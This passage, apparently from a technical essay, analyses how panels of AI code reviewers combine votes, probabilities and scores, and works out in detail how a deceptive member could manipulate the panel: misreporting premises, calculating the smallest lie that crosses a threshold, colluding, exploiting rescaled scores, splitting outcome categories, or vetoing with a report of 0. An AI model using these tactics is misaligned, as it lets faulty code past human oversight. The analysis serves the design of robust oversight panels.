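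The characterisation leads to an impossibility theorem, which Dietrich and List present as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for connected judgments. If the questions are path-connected, the panel's answers are always complete and consistent, and the members' votes can affect the answer to every question, then every non-manipulable rule is a dictatorship. To avoid giving one model all the power, such a panel has to accept some risk of manipulation or leave some questions open.

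As on a single question, this guarantee doesn't cover sabotage. If the panel takes the definition of a flaw as given, the rule that answers yes only when every reviewer does is non-manipulable, but a single saboteur can still get a faulty change approved by answering no.

Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause warming but wants an official panel to deny it, because a tax depends on the panel's finding. Even dictatorship is not strategy-proof for members like this, because the owner would gain by misreporting even as the dictator.

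### Caring about the reasons or only about the verdict

Dietrich and List compare premise voting and conclusion voting for two kinds of member. A reason-oriented member wants the panel's answers on the premises to match its own, and an outcome-oriented member wants only the conclusion to match. Conclusion voting is strategy-proof for both. Premise voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members, because to them the premises p and q are two separate majority votes, but outcome-oriented members can sometimes gain by misreporting their views on the premises.

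Under premise voting, an outcome-oriented member can never do better than to vote no on every premise if it sees no flaw, and yes on every premise if it sees one. If all three reviewers do this, reviewers 2 and 3 vote no on both premises, and the panel finds no flaw, just as it would under conclusion voting. Dietrich and List prove that the two rules always give the same verdict when members vote this way.

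The panel then loses the main benefit of premise voting, which is a reliable account of its reasons. In the example, two of the three reviewers believe the input is untrusted and two believe the check is faulty, but the panel would record the opposite on both questions.

Dietrich and List treat which kind of member a group has as an empirical question. For AI reviewers, the answer might depend on training, since a model rewarded only for correct verdicts may have had little incentive to keep its stated premises accurate. One way to find out would be to ask a model about the input alone, then ask again after telling it how its answer will affect the verdict. If its answers shift towards the verdict it favours, the model is probably outcome-oriented.

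A liar can do harm under either rule. The table below again assumes five reviewers that are each right about each premise 70 percent of the time, independently. In the rows with a liar, one of the five is replaced by a model that knows the truth and votes for the wrong verdict on every question. The false alarm figures are for changes in which exactly one premise is true.

| | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
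|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, all honest | 0.700 | 0.481 |
| Flaws caught, one liar votes no | 0.425 | 0.298 |
| False alarms, all honest | 0.136 | 0.066 |
| False alarms, one liar votes yes | 0.319 | 0.196 |

The liar does more damage under premise voting in both directions. It lowers the share of flaws caught by 28 percentage points, compared with 18 under conclusion voting. Even so, premise voting catches more flaws than conclusion voting when there is a liar on the panel. Suppose two honest reviewers accept both premises, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. If the liar votes no on everything, both premises still pass by three votes to two, while "flaw" gets only two votes out of five. A panel that worries more about missed flaws than about false alarms could reasonably choose premise voting, although it is the more manipulable rule. (If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes,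 as Kohli's judges did, the numbers would be different.)

Extra premises help a liar that wants changes approved, because it only has to get one of them voted down. If a flaw required three premises instead of two, premise voting would catch 59 percent of flaws when all five reviewers are honest and 28 percent when one of the five is a liar.

### How hard it is to find a useful lie

Reviewer 2 can easily work out which lie to tell, but a panel may have to answer dozens of connected questions, and a false answer that improves one result may then spoil another. Computer scientists have asked whether finding a useful lie could take so much computation that it deters manipulation. Endriss and colleagues studied this as a decision problem: given the questions and everyone's judgments, can a particular member get a result it prefers by misreporting?

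They prove that the problem is NP-complete for premise voting. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed lie is easy, but nobody knows how to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. By contrast, computing the panel's own result under premise voting is easy.

This NP-completeness offers little protection against a capable AI. It describes how the hardest cases scale as problems get larger, and a real panel's questions may be few or simple. Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that such results provide protection in practice. Even with ten premises, a member has only 1,024 possible reports, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. An outcome-oriented member facing a single conclusion of the form "p and q" doesn't need to search, since it can vote the same way on both premises. A deceptive member can also be honest by default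 and limit its lies to cases where it finds a useful one quickly.

A rule that takes more computation doesn't obviously help prevent lying, because the panel has to compute the result too. Endriss and colleagues show that finding the outcome of the distance-based rule is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably harder, but they also show how to write the central step as an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which software exists. Slavkovik likewise argues that the amount of computation judgment aggregation requires should not discourage people from using it, since optimisation methods have made other computationally demanding reasoning problems manageable. A deceptive member could use the same methods to test how its lies would affect the result.

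Lack of information is probably a bigger obstacle for a liar than lack of computing power. The NP-completeness result applies to a member that already knows everyone else's judgments. Without that knowledge, it can't tell which lies will change the outcome. Reviewer 2's lie worked because reviewer 3 also voted no on p. If reviewer 3 had voted yes, the panel would still have found a flaw, and reviewer 2 would have been the only one to call the input trusted.

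## Averaging probabilities or scores, and deciding by a threshold

When members report probabilities, the panel can average them and act if the average reaches a threshold. The general form of this rule is the linear pool. Each member i has a fixed weight wᵢ, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The panel's probability for a claim A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

with the same weights for every claim. If all n members have a weight of 1/n, the pool is the ordinary average.

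Averaging gives a modest guarantee of accuracy. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. The Brier score has the same property. In profile B, where the flaw is real, the members' Brier scores average 0.254, and the pooled probability scores 0.206.

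This doesn't help much against a liar, because the members' average includes the liar's own bad score. If the code in profile A really has a flaw, the report of 0.01 gets a logarithmic score of −4.61 and lowers the members' average to −1.33. The pool scores −0.73, well above that average but below what each of the four honest members would have scored alone.

### Why the average and not some other formula

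The classic argument for linear pooling starts from two conditions. Independence, as with votes, requires the panel's probability for a claim to depend only on the members' probabilities for that claim. Consensus preservation requires the panel to give probability 1 to any claim that all its members give probability 1. Around 1980 McConway, and separately Aczél and Wagner, proved that only linear pools satisfy both conditions when the panel gives a probability to every combination of its claims and there are at least three possibilities to distinguish. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) sets out this result and extends it.

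Suppose a code change is clean, has a minor bug or has a serious one. Each member's three probabilities add up to 1, and the panel's must too. The two conditions turn out to force the panel to use the same function D for every claim. If x, y and z are the lists of the members' probabilities for the three possibilities, then

D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1.

If every member gives a claim probability 0, the panel must also give it 0, so setting z to zero gives D(x) + D(y) = 1 whenever x and y add up to 1. Combining this with the earlier equation in x, y and z gives D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted averages.

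A rule that sharpens the average fails this test. If it turns averages of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the results add up to only 0.9. The panel could rescale them, but its probability for a minor bug would then depend on what the members reported about the other two possibilities.

Independence lets the panel process its questions one at a time, and it prevents whoever draws up the list from changing the answer to one question by adding or removing others. But the theorem gives the code panel no reason to average if its only question is whether there is a flaw, because many other formulas satisfy both conditions when there are just two possibilities. Dietrich and List show that a list like p, q and "flaw" is enough to force linear pooling if the panel respects unanimity in a somewhat stronger sense.

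### The three reviewers again, with probabilities

In the earlier example, the majority votes of three reviewers accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion. Suppose each reviewer now reports a probability of 0.9 for a premise it voted yes on and 0.1 for one it voted no on. Each reviewer treats p (the input is untrusted) and q (the check is faulty) as statistically independent, so it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a flaw.

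| Reviewer | p | q | p and q: there is a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.330 |

The averages are coherent, meaning that a single rational agent could hold all of them. That agent would give 0.330 to both premises being true, 0.303 to p alone, 0.303 to q alone and 0.063 to neither.

Averaging probabilities escapes List and Pettit's impossibility theorem by relaxing completeness, the condition that the panel must accept either a proposition or its negation. The panel can instead report a probability, such as 0.633. Averaging still meets most of the theorem's conditions, since it works for all coherent reports, treats members equally and uses the same formula for every proposition.

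Dietrich and List explain that if the panel's answers have to be 0 or 1, a weighted average of zeros and ones is guaranteed to be a legal answer only if one member has all the weight. The same conditions that lead to averaging for probabilities therefore lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments. Allowing values between 0 and 1 matters more for the panel's answers than for the members' reports. Averaging the reviewers' original votes, with yes as 1 and no as 0, gives 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333, which are coherent too.

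All three reviewers considered p and q independent, but averaging their probabilities loses that independence. The panel's probability for both is 0.33, whereas independence would require 0.633 times 0.633, or 0.40. Under the panel's averaged probabilities, learning that the input is untrusted would lower the probability of a faulty check from 0.63 to 0.52.

That makes sense if the panel is unsure which reviewer to believe. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is exactly right when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies, as when "Cambridge" in a question might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If exactly one reviewer is right about the code, learning that the input is untrusted is evidence against reviewer 3, one of the two that thought the check was faulty. If the reviewers instead hold separate pieces of evidence, this link between p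 and q is an artefact of the averaging. According to Dietrich and List, every non-dictatorial rule that satisfies independence has this problem when the panel gives probabilities to all combinations of its claims.

The panel could keep the two premises independent by averaging the reports on each and multiplying the results, which would put the probability of a flaw at 0.40 instead of 0.33. Choosing between these methods is a milder form of the choice between premise voting and conclusion voting, and it affects the decision whenever the panel's threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.40.

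### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

The contradiction returns when the panel turns its averages into findings. If it accepts every claim with an average probability of at least 0.5, it accepts that the input is untrusted (0.633), that the check is faulty (0.633) and that there is no flaw (0.67).

As with votes, accepting only claims with a probability above 2/3 would prevent this, because three claims that can't all be true can't all be that probable. The panel would then conclude that there is no flaw and leave both premises open.

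But for any threshold below 1, a long enough list of claims brings the problem back. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this in 1961 as the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim that likely must accept that each ticket will lose, which implies that no ticket will win. A panel reviewing code could make the same mistake. Suppose a failed test proves that one of 100 files contains a bug, and the panel gives each file a 0.01 probability of being the one. If it accepts "this file is clean" at a threshold of 0.99, it will clear all 100.

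Douven and Romeijn show in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* that this is the reviewers' problem in another form, with voters in place of possible worlds. If 100 members are each certain that the bug is in a different file, the members clear every file by 99 votes to 1, just as every ticket in a 100-ticket lottery is 99 percent likely to lose.

They use this parallel to extend List and Pettit's theorem to rules that violate independence. A rule may now combine the votes on every question in any way, however complicated, provided that it ignores the meaning and order of the claims. The panel must also accept "A and B" whenever it accepts A and B separately. Suppose such a rule clears file 1. Exchanging the roles of two members turns "file 1 is clean" into "file 2 is clean" without changing the pattern of support, so the rule must also clear file 2. Repeating this clears every file.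 For profiles like this one, the only consistent rules of this kind accept a claim only when the vote for it is unanimous.

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove a similar result about turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs. They ask for a rule that

- works for every coherent set of probabilities,
- settles each claim on the basis of that claim's probability alone,
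- keeps the answers as they are if every probability is already 0 or 1, and
- always gives complete and consistent answers.

If such a rule existed, a panel could apply it to the share of members voting for each claim. This would give a voting rule that treats members equally but meets a set of conditions that only dictatorships can meet. So no such rule can exist once the claims include all the combinations of p and q.

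If the panel may leave claims open but must accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts, the one remaining rule is to accept a claim only if its probability is exactly 1. This would be unworkable on a panel that averages probabilities, because the average reaches 1 only if every member with any weight reports 1. Any one of them could block a finding by reporting 0.99.

The panel could instead apply the threshold only to the premises and deduce the rest from them, but this has the same weakness as premise voting. In an example from Dietrich and List, three claims each have a probability of 2/3, so a threshold of 2/3 accepts all three, although the probability that they are all true is zero.

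A panel that only has to decide what to do can avoid all this by not turning its probabilities into findings. It can apply the expected-cost rule, which sends a change for human review if the probability of a flaw is greater than the relative cost of review, c. The reviewers' average for "flaw" is 0.33, so if c is 0.20, the panel orders a review even though a flaw is less likely than not. It doesn't have to accept or reject p or q, and can record the probability of each as 0.633.

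With the 100 files, the panel should inspect every file if inspecting one costs less than a hundredth of the damage the bug would do. It can also decide not to inspect a file without declaring that file clean. The paradox arises from treating many nearly certain claims as if all of them were true. A decision based on expected cost avoids this because it includes the small probability that each claim is wrong.

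### How far one liar can move the average

On a panel of n equally weighted members, one report can change the average by at most 1/n, which happens when it moves from one end of the scale to the other. On the code panel, that limit is 0.20. A liar can usually change the average by less, because its honest judgment usually falls between 0 and 1. The fifth member's honest judgment in profile A is 0.60, so by lying it can lower the average by at most 0.12 or raise it by at most 0.08.

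That is enough to change the decision. With an honest fifth report, the average in profile A would be 0.60 and the panel would block the change. The report of 0.01 lowers it to 0.482, so the flaw passes. In profile B the average is 0.546, and the panel correctly blocks the change, because the one member that found the flaw can make its confidence count. Majority voting fails in profile B and succeeds in profile A. (Discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging would also stop the liar in A, but it would throw away the 0.98 in B.)

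Knowing the threshold t and the sum S of the other reports, a liar can calculate the mildest lie that works. The change passes if the liar reports anything below

nt − S.

In profile A the limit is 5 × 0.5 − 2.40 = 0.10, so a report of 0.09 would have been enough. The next table gives this limit for other cases, with a threshold of 0.5 and one liar on the panel.

| Honest members' average | Panel of 5: report needed to get approval | Panel of 11: report needed to get approval |
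|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | below 0.46 | below 0.40 |
| 0.52 | below 0.42 | below 0.30 |
| 0.54 | below 0.34 | below 0.10 |
| 0.55 | below 0.30 | impossible |
| 0.60 | below 0.10 | impossible |
| 0.63 | impossible | impossible |

A liar can tell a smaller lie when the honest members' reports are closer to the threshold, or when it colludes with other liars. If three honest members each report 0.60, two liars can get the change approved by reporting 0.34 each.

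A single liar on a panel of five can decide the outcome in at least one direction if the honest members' average is between 0.375 and 0.625. The cases in which it could decide a majority vote can differ. In profile A, the honest votes are unanimous, but the average is vulnerable because nobody is very sure. Suppose the four honest members report 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45. Their votes split evenly, so a liar would decide a majority vote. But even if the liar reports 0, the average is 0.55 and the panel still blocks the change.

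The threshold also determines which kind of sabotage is easier. If reviews take little effort and the panel of five acts at 0.20, any member can trigger one by reporting 1, even if the others all report 0. Getting a bad change through is harder, because a deceptive member who reports 0 succeeds only if the four honest members average below 0.25. In general, any member of a panel of n can trigger a review alone if the threshold is 1/n or less, and can prevent one alone if it is above 1 − 1/n.

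A liar can do more damage if the panel averages each premise and multiplies the averages than if it averages the probabilities of a flaw directly. On a panel of five, one member's influence on the probability of a flaw rises from 0.20 to as much as 0.36, because it can lower both factors. In the table of probabilities, reviewer 2's honest probability of a flaw is 0.09, so it can lower the direct average only from 0.33 to 0.30. If the panel multiplies averaged premises, reviewer 2 can lower the result from 0.40 to 0.20 by reporting 0 on both. With a review cost of 0.25, the panel would release the change only in the second case.

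To change the decision, a deceptive model only has to move the average probability across the threshold. Averages of probabilities look very robust by one measure, since the average falls to 0 only if every model reports 0, but changing the decision seldom requires moving the average that far.

### Scores need a common scale

A probability of 0.8 means the same thing from every calibrated model, but a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't, because models differ in how generously they score and how much of the scale they use.

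Suppose three judges grade two patches out of 10. The first two rarely give scores outside 5 to 8, and both give patch A a 7 and patch B a 6. The third uses the whole scale and gives A a 2 and B a 10. B wins with an average of 7.33 against 5.33, although two of the three judges prefer A. B would have won as long as the third judge scored it more than two points above A. The third judge may spread its scores this widely out of habit, but a judge could also do so deliberately to make B win, without lying about which patch it prefers.

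One common remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. Each judge then has equal influence on the choice between the two patches, and A wins. But a liar can also exploit this method when there are many items to grade. If it gives 100 items the same score and one item a higher score, that item's standardised score is 10. An honest judge whose scores follow a bell curve would very rarely go above 3. The liar gives up its influence over the other 100 items, and its pattern of scores is easy to spot, but it gains a lot of influence over the item it targets.

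Probabilities can have the same problem if members aren't calibrated. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, study AI judges that compare two texts at a time and give the probability that the first is better. A standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a quality s and sets the probability that text i beats text j to

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

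Qian and colleagues show that fitting this model to all the judges' probabilities gives the same ranking as averaging the probabilities first. Both methods assume that every judge translates a difference in quality into a probability in the same way.

Their alternative divides the difference in quality by a number σ specific to each judge. For a difference of 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should report 0.88 and a judge with a σ of 2 should report 0.62, though both hold the same opinion about the texts. If these judges disagreed about which text was better, plain averaging would favor the first judge's choice, since the average of 0.88 and 0.38 is 0.63. The method estimates the texts' qualities and each judge's σ together, without human labels, and it consistently did better than averaging in their tests. The judges it rated more reliable also had fewer cycles in their preferences.

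This corrects for honest differences in how judges use the scale, but a judge that lies only occasionally could probably still get a small σ, which would give it more influence on the ranking.

The panel could also record only which text each judge prefers, not the probabilities. Qian and colleagues find that this sometimes gives better rankings with a single judge, and they attribute the improvement to inconsistent probabilities. Recording only preferences removes the advantage a judge gets from using the whole scale, but, as in majority voting, a strong preference then counts no more than a slight one.

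### Agreeing on an action for contradictory reasons

Panel members can also recommend an action instead of reporting what they believe. Their recommendations then depend on their values as well as their beliefs, and even a unanimous vote can be misleading.

Suppose two members are deciding whether to switch on a new filter for incoming data, and nobody knows whether it will be strict or lenient. Member 1 cares most about security and wants a strict filter, because a lenient one would create a false sense of safety. Member 2 cares most about users whose data might be rejected, and wants a lenient one. Each member compares the outcomes with leaving the filter off, which counts as 0.

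| | Probability that it is strict | Value if strict | Value if lenient | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both members vote to switch the filter on, because each assigns a high probability to the kind it favors. But whichever kind it turns out to be, one member gains 1 and the other loses 2. In this example, if the panel averages the beliefs and the values separately and then calculates the expected value, it leaves the filter off, whatever probability it settles on.

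Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had already proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option if every member would prefer another (the Pareto condition). Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must be those of one particular member. A panel that wants to pool its members' beliefs separately from their values must therefore be willing to overrule a unanimous vote on what to do.

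Mongin answers that a unanimous vote deserves this much respect only if the members also agree on their reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler formalize a similar idea by restricting the Pareto condition to choices on which the members' beliefs agree. They show that the group's beliefs and values must then each be weighted averages of the members'.

Another reason to pool beliefs first in a panel of AI models is that the people who run the panel usually know better than its members how harmful a delay or a security breach would be. They can ask the members only for the probability of a flaw and set the threshold themselves. The panel was set up to judge whether the code has a flaw, but a member might vote to approve a change either because it thinks a flaw is unlikely or because it thinks the code is probably broken but considers review too expensive.

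Asking members for probabilities instead of votes also makes deception easier to detect. A member that votes to approve faulty code can always claim it did so to avoid a delay, and later events can't disprove that. But if it reports a 0.01 probability of a fault for each of many changes and a tenth of them turn out to be faulty, its record will show that something is wrong.

Members asked only for probabilities can still let their values affect what they report, and averaging does nothing to discourage this. Suppose a member thinks the panel should review any change with more than a 10 percent chance of a flaw, but the official threshold is 50 percent. If it believes the chance is 30 percent, it may report 90 percent to make a review more likely.

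Separating beliefs from values still leaves open how to combine the beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) also requires the group to respond to new evidence as a single rational agent would. Under some mild further conditions, the group must still average its members' values, but it must combine their probabilities geometrically, by raising each to the power of its member's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the group's probabilities sum to 1.

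## Combining odds, and which pooling rule forecasts best among honest members

For a yes-or-no question, Dietrich's geometric rule amounts to averaging log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it, with no limit in either direction. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the members' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Multiplicative pooling adds the log-odds instead, which is the same as multiplying the odds.

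If two members report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, their odds are 3/7 and 4. Multiplying the odds gives 12/7, or a probability of 0.63. Logarithmic pooling takes the square root of that product, which gives a probability of 0.57, and the plain average of the probabilities is 0.55. Multiplying differs more from the other two rules when members agree. If both report 0.8, logarithmic pooling and plain averaging give 0.80, but multiplying the odds gives 16, or a probability of 0.94.

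### When multiplying odds is right

By Bayes' rule, a member's odds after seeing some evidence are its earlier odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two members start from the same prior odds r and see evidence with likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂. They report odds of rL₁ and rL₂. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false, someone who saw both would have odds of

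r × L₁ × L₂ = (rL₁)(rL₂) / r.

So a panel of two should multiply the reported odds and divide once by the prior odds, r, because both reports already include them. A panel of n members should divide by r n − 1 times. If the prior odds are even, r is 1 and the panel only needs to multiply.

The correction matters a lot for rare events. Suppose one code change in ten has a flaw, and two reviewers with independent evidence each report a probability of 0.30, triple the starting figure. The correct combined odds are (3/7)² × 9 = 1.65, a probability of 0.62. Averaging gives 0.30, and multiplying the odds without the correction gives 0.16. When the claim is likely from the start, leaving out the correction makes the result too high. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the prior is 0.80 and both experts report 0.89. Multiplying their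 odds gives 0.985, but the correct probability is 0.941.

AI models that read the same code and learned from much the same text don't have independent evidence. If nine judges each report 0.70, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.9995. If the nine provide only as much information as two independent judges, as Kohli's did, about 0.84 would be more reasonable.

Tammet and colleagues work out when each of the three answers to 0.3 and 0.8 is correct:

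- 0.55 is right if the reports describe two equally likely cases and only one of them applies, as with the two Cambridges.
- 0.63 is right if the reports rest on independent evidence and a prior of 0.5. (If the prior were 0.3, the member reporting 0.3 would have learned nothing, and the answer would be 0.80.)
- 0.57 is right if the evidence is independent but both members are overconfident and state log-odds twice as large as they should. Their evidence really supports 0.40 and 0.67, and multiplying those odds gives 0.57.

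They also simulated these situations and measured how much logarithmic score, in bits per question, a panel loses by using the wrong rule. Each bit lost halves the final wealth of a gambler who bets according to the pooled probabilities, so losing 0.089 bits on each of 100 questions leaves the gambler with about 1/478 of the wealth the right rule would have produced.

| How the two reports arise | Average | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
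|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases, one of which applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The logarithmic pool is never the worst of the three, so it is a reasonable choice when the panel's situation is unknown. Multiplying is best when its assumptions hold and worst in the other two rows.

### New evidence and merged outcomes

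Logarithmic pooling has a property called external Bayesianity. If all the members learn the same new fact, the pooled probability is the same whether the panel updates before or after pooling. Tammet and colleagues credit the result to a 1984 paper by Christian Genest.

Suppose a test fails, and a failure is four times as likely if the code has a flaw as if it doesn't. Updating on the failure multiplies each member's odds of a flaw by 4. If two members start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, logarithmic pooling gives 0.84 whether the members see the result before reporting or the panel adds it after pooling. Averaging gives 0.79 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, so whoever decides when to circulate the result has some control over the answer. Multiplying the members' odds together produces a larger gap, 0.96 against 0.87, because the same test is counted twice when both members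 update before reporting.

This property has a drawback when a question has more than two possible answers. The general formula, which Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) use in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, rescales the results so that they sum to 1, which makes the pooled probabilities depend on how finely someone has divided the outcomes.

Suppose two reviewers both think a change has a 0.60 probability of a flaw but disagree about the kind.

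| | Clean | Minor flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If the panel pools only the probability that there is a flaw, it gets 0.60. If it pools the probabilities of all three outcomes and then adds those for the two kinds of flaw, it gets 0.28 and approves the change. Linear pooling gives 0.60 either way.

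A liar could use this without appearing to doubt that there is a flaw. Suppose four honest reviewers report what reviewer 1 does, and the liar reports 0.40 for clean, 0.0001 for minor and 0.5999 for serious. All five put the probability of a flaw at 0.60, but the panel's pooled probability of a flaw falls to 0.24. If the panel had asked only whether there was a flaw, the liar would have had to report a probability of about 0.0006 to lower the result as much. A panel that pools log-odds should therefore ask directly for the probability of the event it will act on, rather than calculate it from pooled probabilities for finer categories.

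### How one member can veto the rest

Log-odds have no limits, so a liar can shift their average by any amount. In profile A, the four honest members report probabilities between 0.55 and 0.65. This table gives the panel's result for different reports from the fifth member.

| Fifth member's report | Average | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.885 |
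| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.362 |
| 0.01 | 0.482 | 0.356 | 0.049 |
| 0.0001 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0.480 | 0 | 0 |

When probabilities are averaged, the liar gains almost nothing by going below 0.01, but in log-odds the step from 0.01 to 0.0001 is nearly as large as the step from 0.60 to 0.01. A report of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so it forces the result to 0 unless another member reports 1. A report of 1 forces the result to 1 in the same way. If one member reports 0 and another reports 1, the formula is undefined, and Peng and colleagues return 0.5.

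A liar that only needs to cross the threshold also has an easier task under logarithmic pooling. To get the change in profile A approved, it must report less than 0.10 under averaging, but anything below 0.164 is enough under logarithmic pooling. Larger panels also help less than they do under averaging. If ten honest members all report 0.60, an eleventh can't bring the average below 0.5, but it can bring the logarithmic pool below 0.5 by reporting anything under 0.017.

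The same sensitivity is useful in profile B, where the member reporting 0.98 has found a real flaw. The logarithmic pool is 0.64, with a Brier score of 0.129, compared with 0.546 and 0.206 for the average. If that member reported 0.9999 instead, the logarithmic pool would rise to 0.84, but the average would rise only to 0.55.

A panel can remove the veto by clipping reports, which means treating anything below a limit ε as ε and anything above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. No member's log-odds can then be further from zero than

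L = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

If the other members' log-odds add up to S and no member's log-odds can go below −L, one liar can lower the average log-odds of a panel of n to (S − L)/n. In profile A, S is 1.63. With a lower limit of 0.01 on each member's probability, L is 4.60, so the liar can lower the average to −0.59, which is a probability of 0.356.

| Clipping limit ε | Lowest result a liar can force in profile A | Result in profile B |
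|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.080 | 0.640 |
| 0.001 | 0.258 | 0.640 |
| 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.640 |
| 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| 0.17 | 0.502 | 0.529 |

With a limit of 0.17, the panel blocks the change in both profiles, which neither majority voting nor plain averaging did. Any limit from 0.164 to 0.267 has the same effect, and clipping makes plain averaging work too, with limits from 0.10 to 0.25. But it's easy to choose a limit that works after seeing the answers. This one works because the honest members in profile A lean further towards "flaw" than the cautious members in profile B lean away from it. If the four honest members each reported 0.55, a liar could still get the change approved.

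Tight clipping has another drawback. A panel that raises every report to at least 0.17 can never produce a result below 0.17, so if review is worthwhile at 0.10, the panel will send every case for review. Such a panel needs a lower minimum, which gives a liar more influence over the result.

The code panel must clip each member's report before pooling, not just the pooled result. Tammet and colleagues keep their pooled probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999 so that a single wrong certainty can't ruin a rule's score. This is sensible for scoring, but on the code panel a single report of 0 would still bring the result down to 0.000001.

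### Extremising

If members have partly separate evidence, the right combined log-odds usually lie between the average and the sum of their individual log-odds. Forecasting researchers reach such a value by extremising, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With two members, a factor of 1 gives plain logarithmic pooling, and a factor of 2 is equivalent to multiplying their odds.

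The idea became popular through human forecasting tournaments. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues published a model with a single factor of this kind, and Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why it should help. First, members hold partly independent information, like the two reviewers who each reported 0.30. Second, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If a forecaster should say 0.98 but makes random errors, the errors can lower the report a long way but raise it by at most 0.02, so the average is too moderate. According to Tammet and colleagues, extremising improved tournament scores in both studies.

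The right factor depends on the panel. In Tammet and colleagues' simulations with two members, it was 1 when both had seen the same evidence, 2 when their evidence was independent, and 4 when it was independent and both members were underconfident by half. When each member had one shared observation and one of its own, the best factor was 1.2. Even that lost 0.044 bits per question, because the ideal adjustment varied from case to case and no fixed factor could match it.

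Extremising also magnifies the effect of a lie. It leaves the result on the same side of 0.5, but it can change decisions made at other thresholds. In profile A, the liar's report of 0.01 brings the logarithmic pool down to 0.356, and extremising by a factor of 2 lowers it further to 0.234. If the panel orders a review above 0.25, it would then miss a flaw that it would have caught without extremising.

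### Guarantees when nobody knows how the evidence overlaps

One can look for a rule that does tolerably well in every situation, instead of estimating the factor from past questions. Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Rann Smorodinsky did this in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2018). They compare a rule with an ideal observer who knows the prior and exactly how each expert's evidence arises. A rule's regret is the average squared difference between its probability and the ideal observer's, and they try to keep the worst-case regret low.

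For two honest experts with independent evidence, averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This happens, for example, when a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, one expert knows whether it is true, and the other knows nothing and reports 0.5. The average is then 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, when it should be 1 or 0, so the squared error is always 0.0625.

Chen and colleagues study a harder version, in which the outcome may be uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the situation. For example, the best possible weather data may still give only a 70 percent chance of rain. Their rule adds the two experts' log-odds and multiplies the sum by 0.585, which is an extremising factor of 1.17. Its worst-case regret is 0.0255, and they prove that no rule can get below 0.0234, so another rule could improve on it only slightly. The rules that Arieli and colleagues designed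 for the original problem have a worst-case regret of just over 0.03 in this version.

All these figures assume that the experts' evidence is independent. With no restriction on how the evidence overlaps, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.25, and a rule that ignores the experts and always answers 0.5 achieves it. The earlier figures may therefore not apply to AI models with heavily correlated errors.

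These results depend just as much on honesty. Averaging does badly in the example because it gives only half the weight to an expert that is certain. The log-odds rule does well because it accepts a lone report of 0 or 1 as final, but a liar can use such a report to override the other experts.

### Tests on panels of AI models

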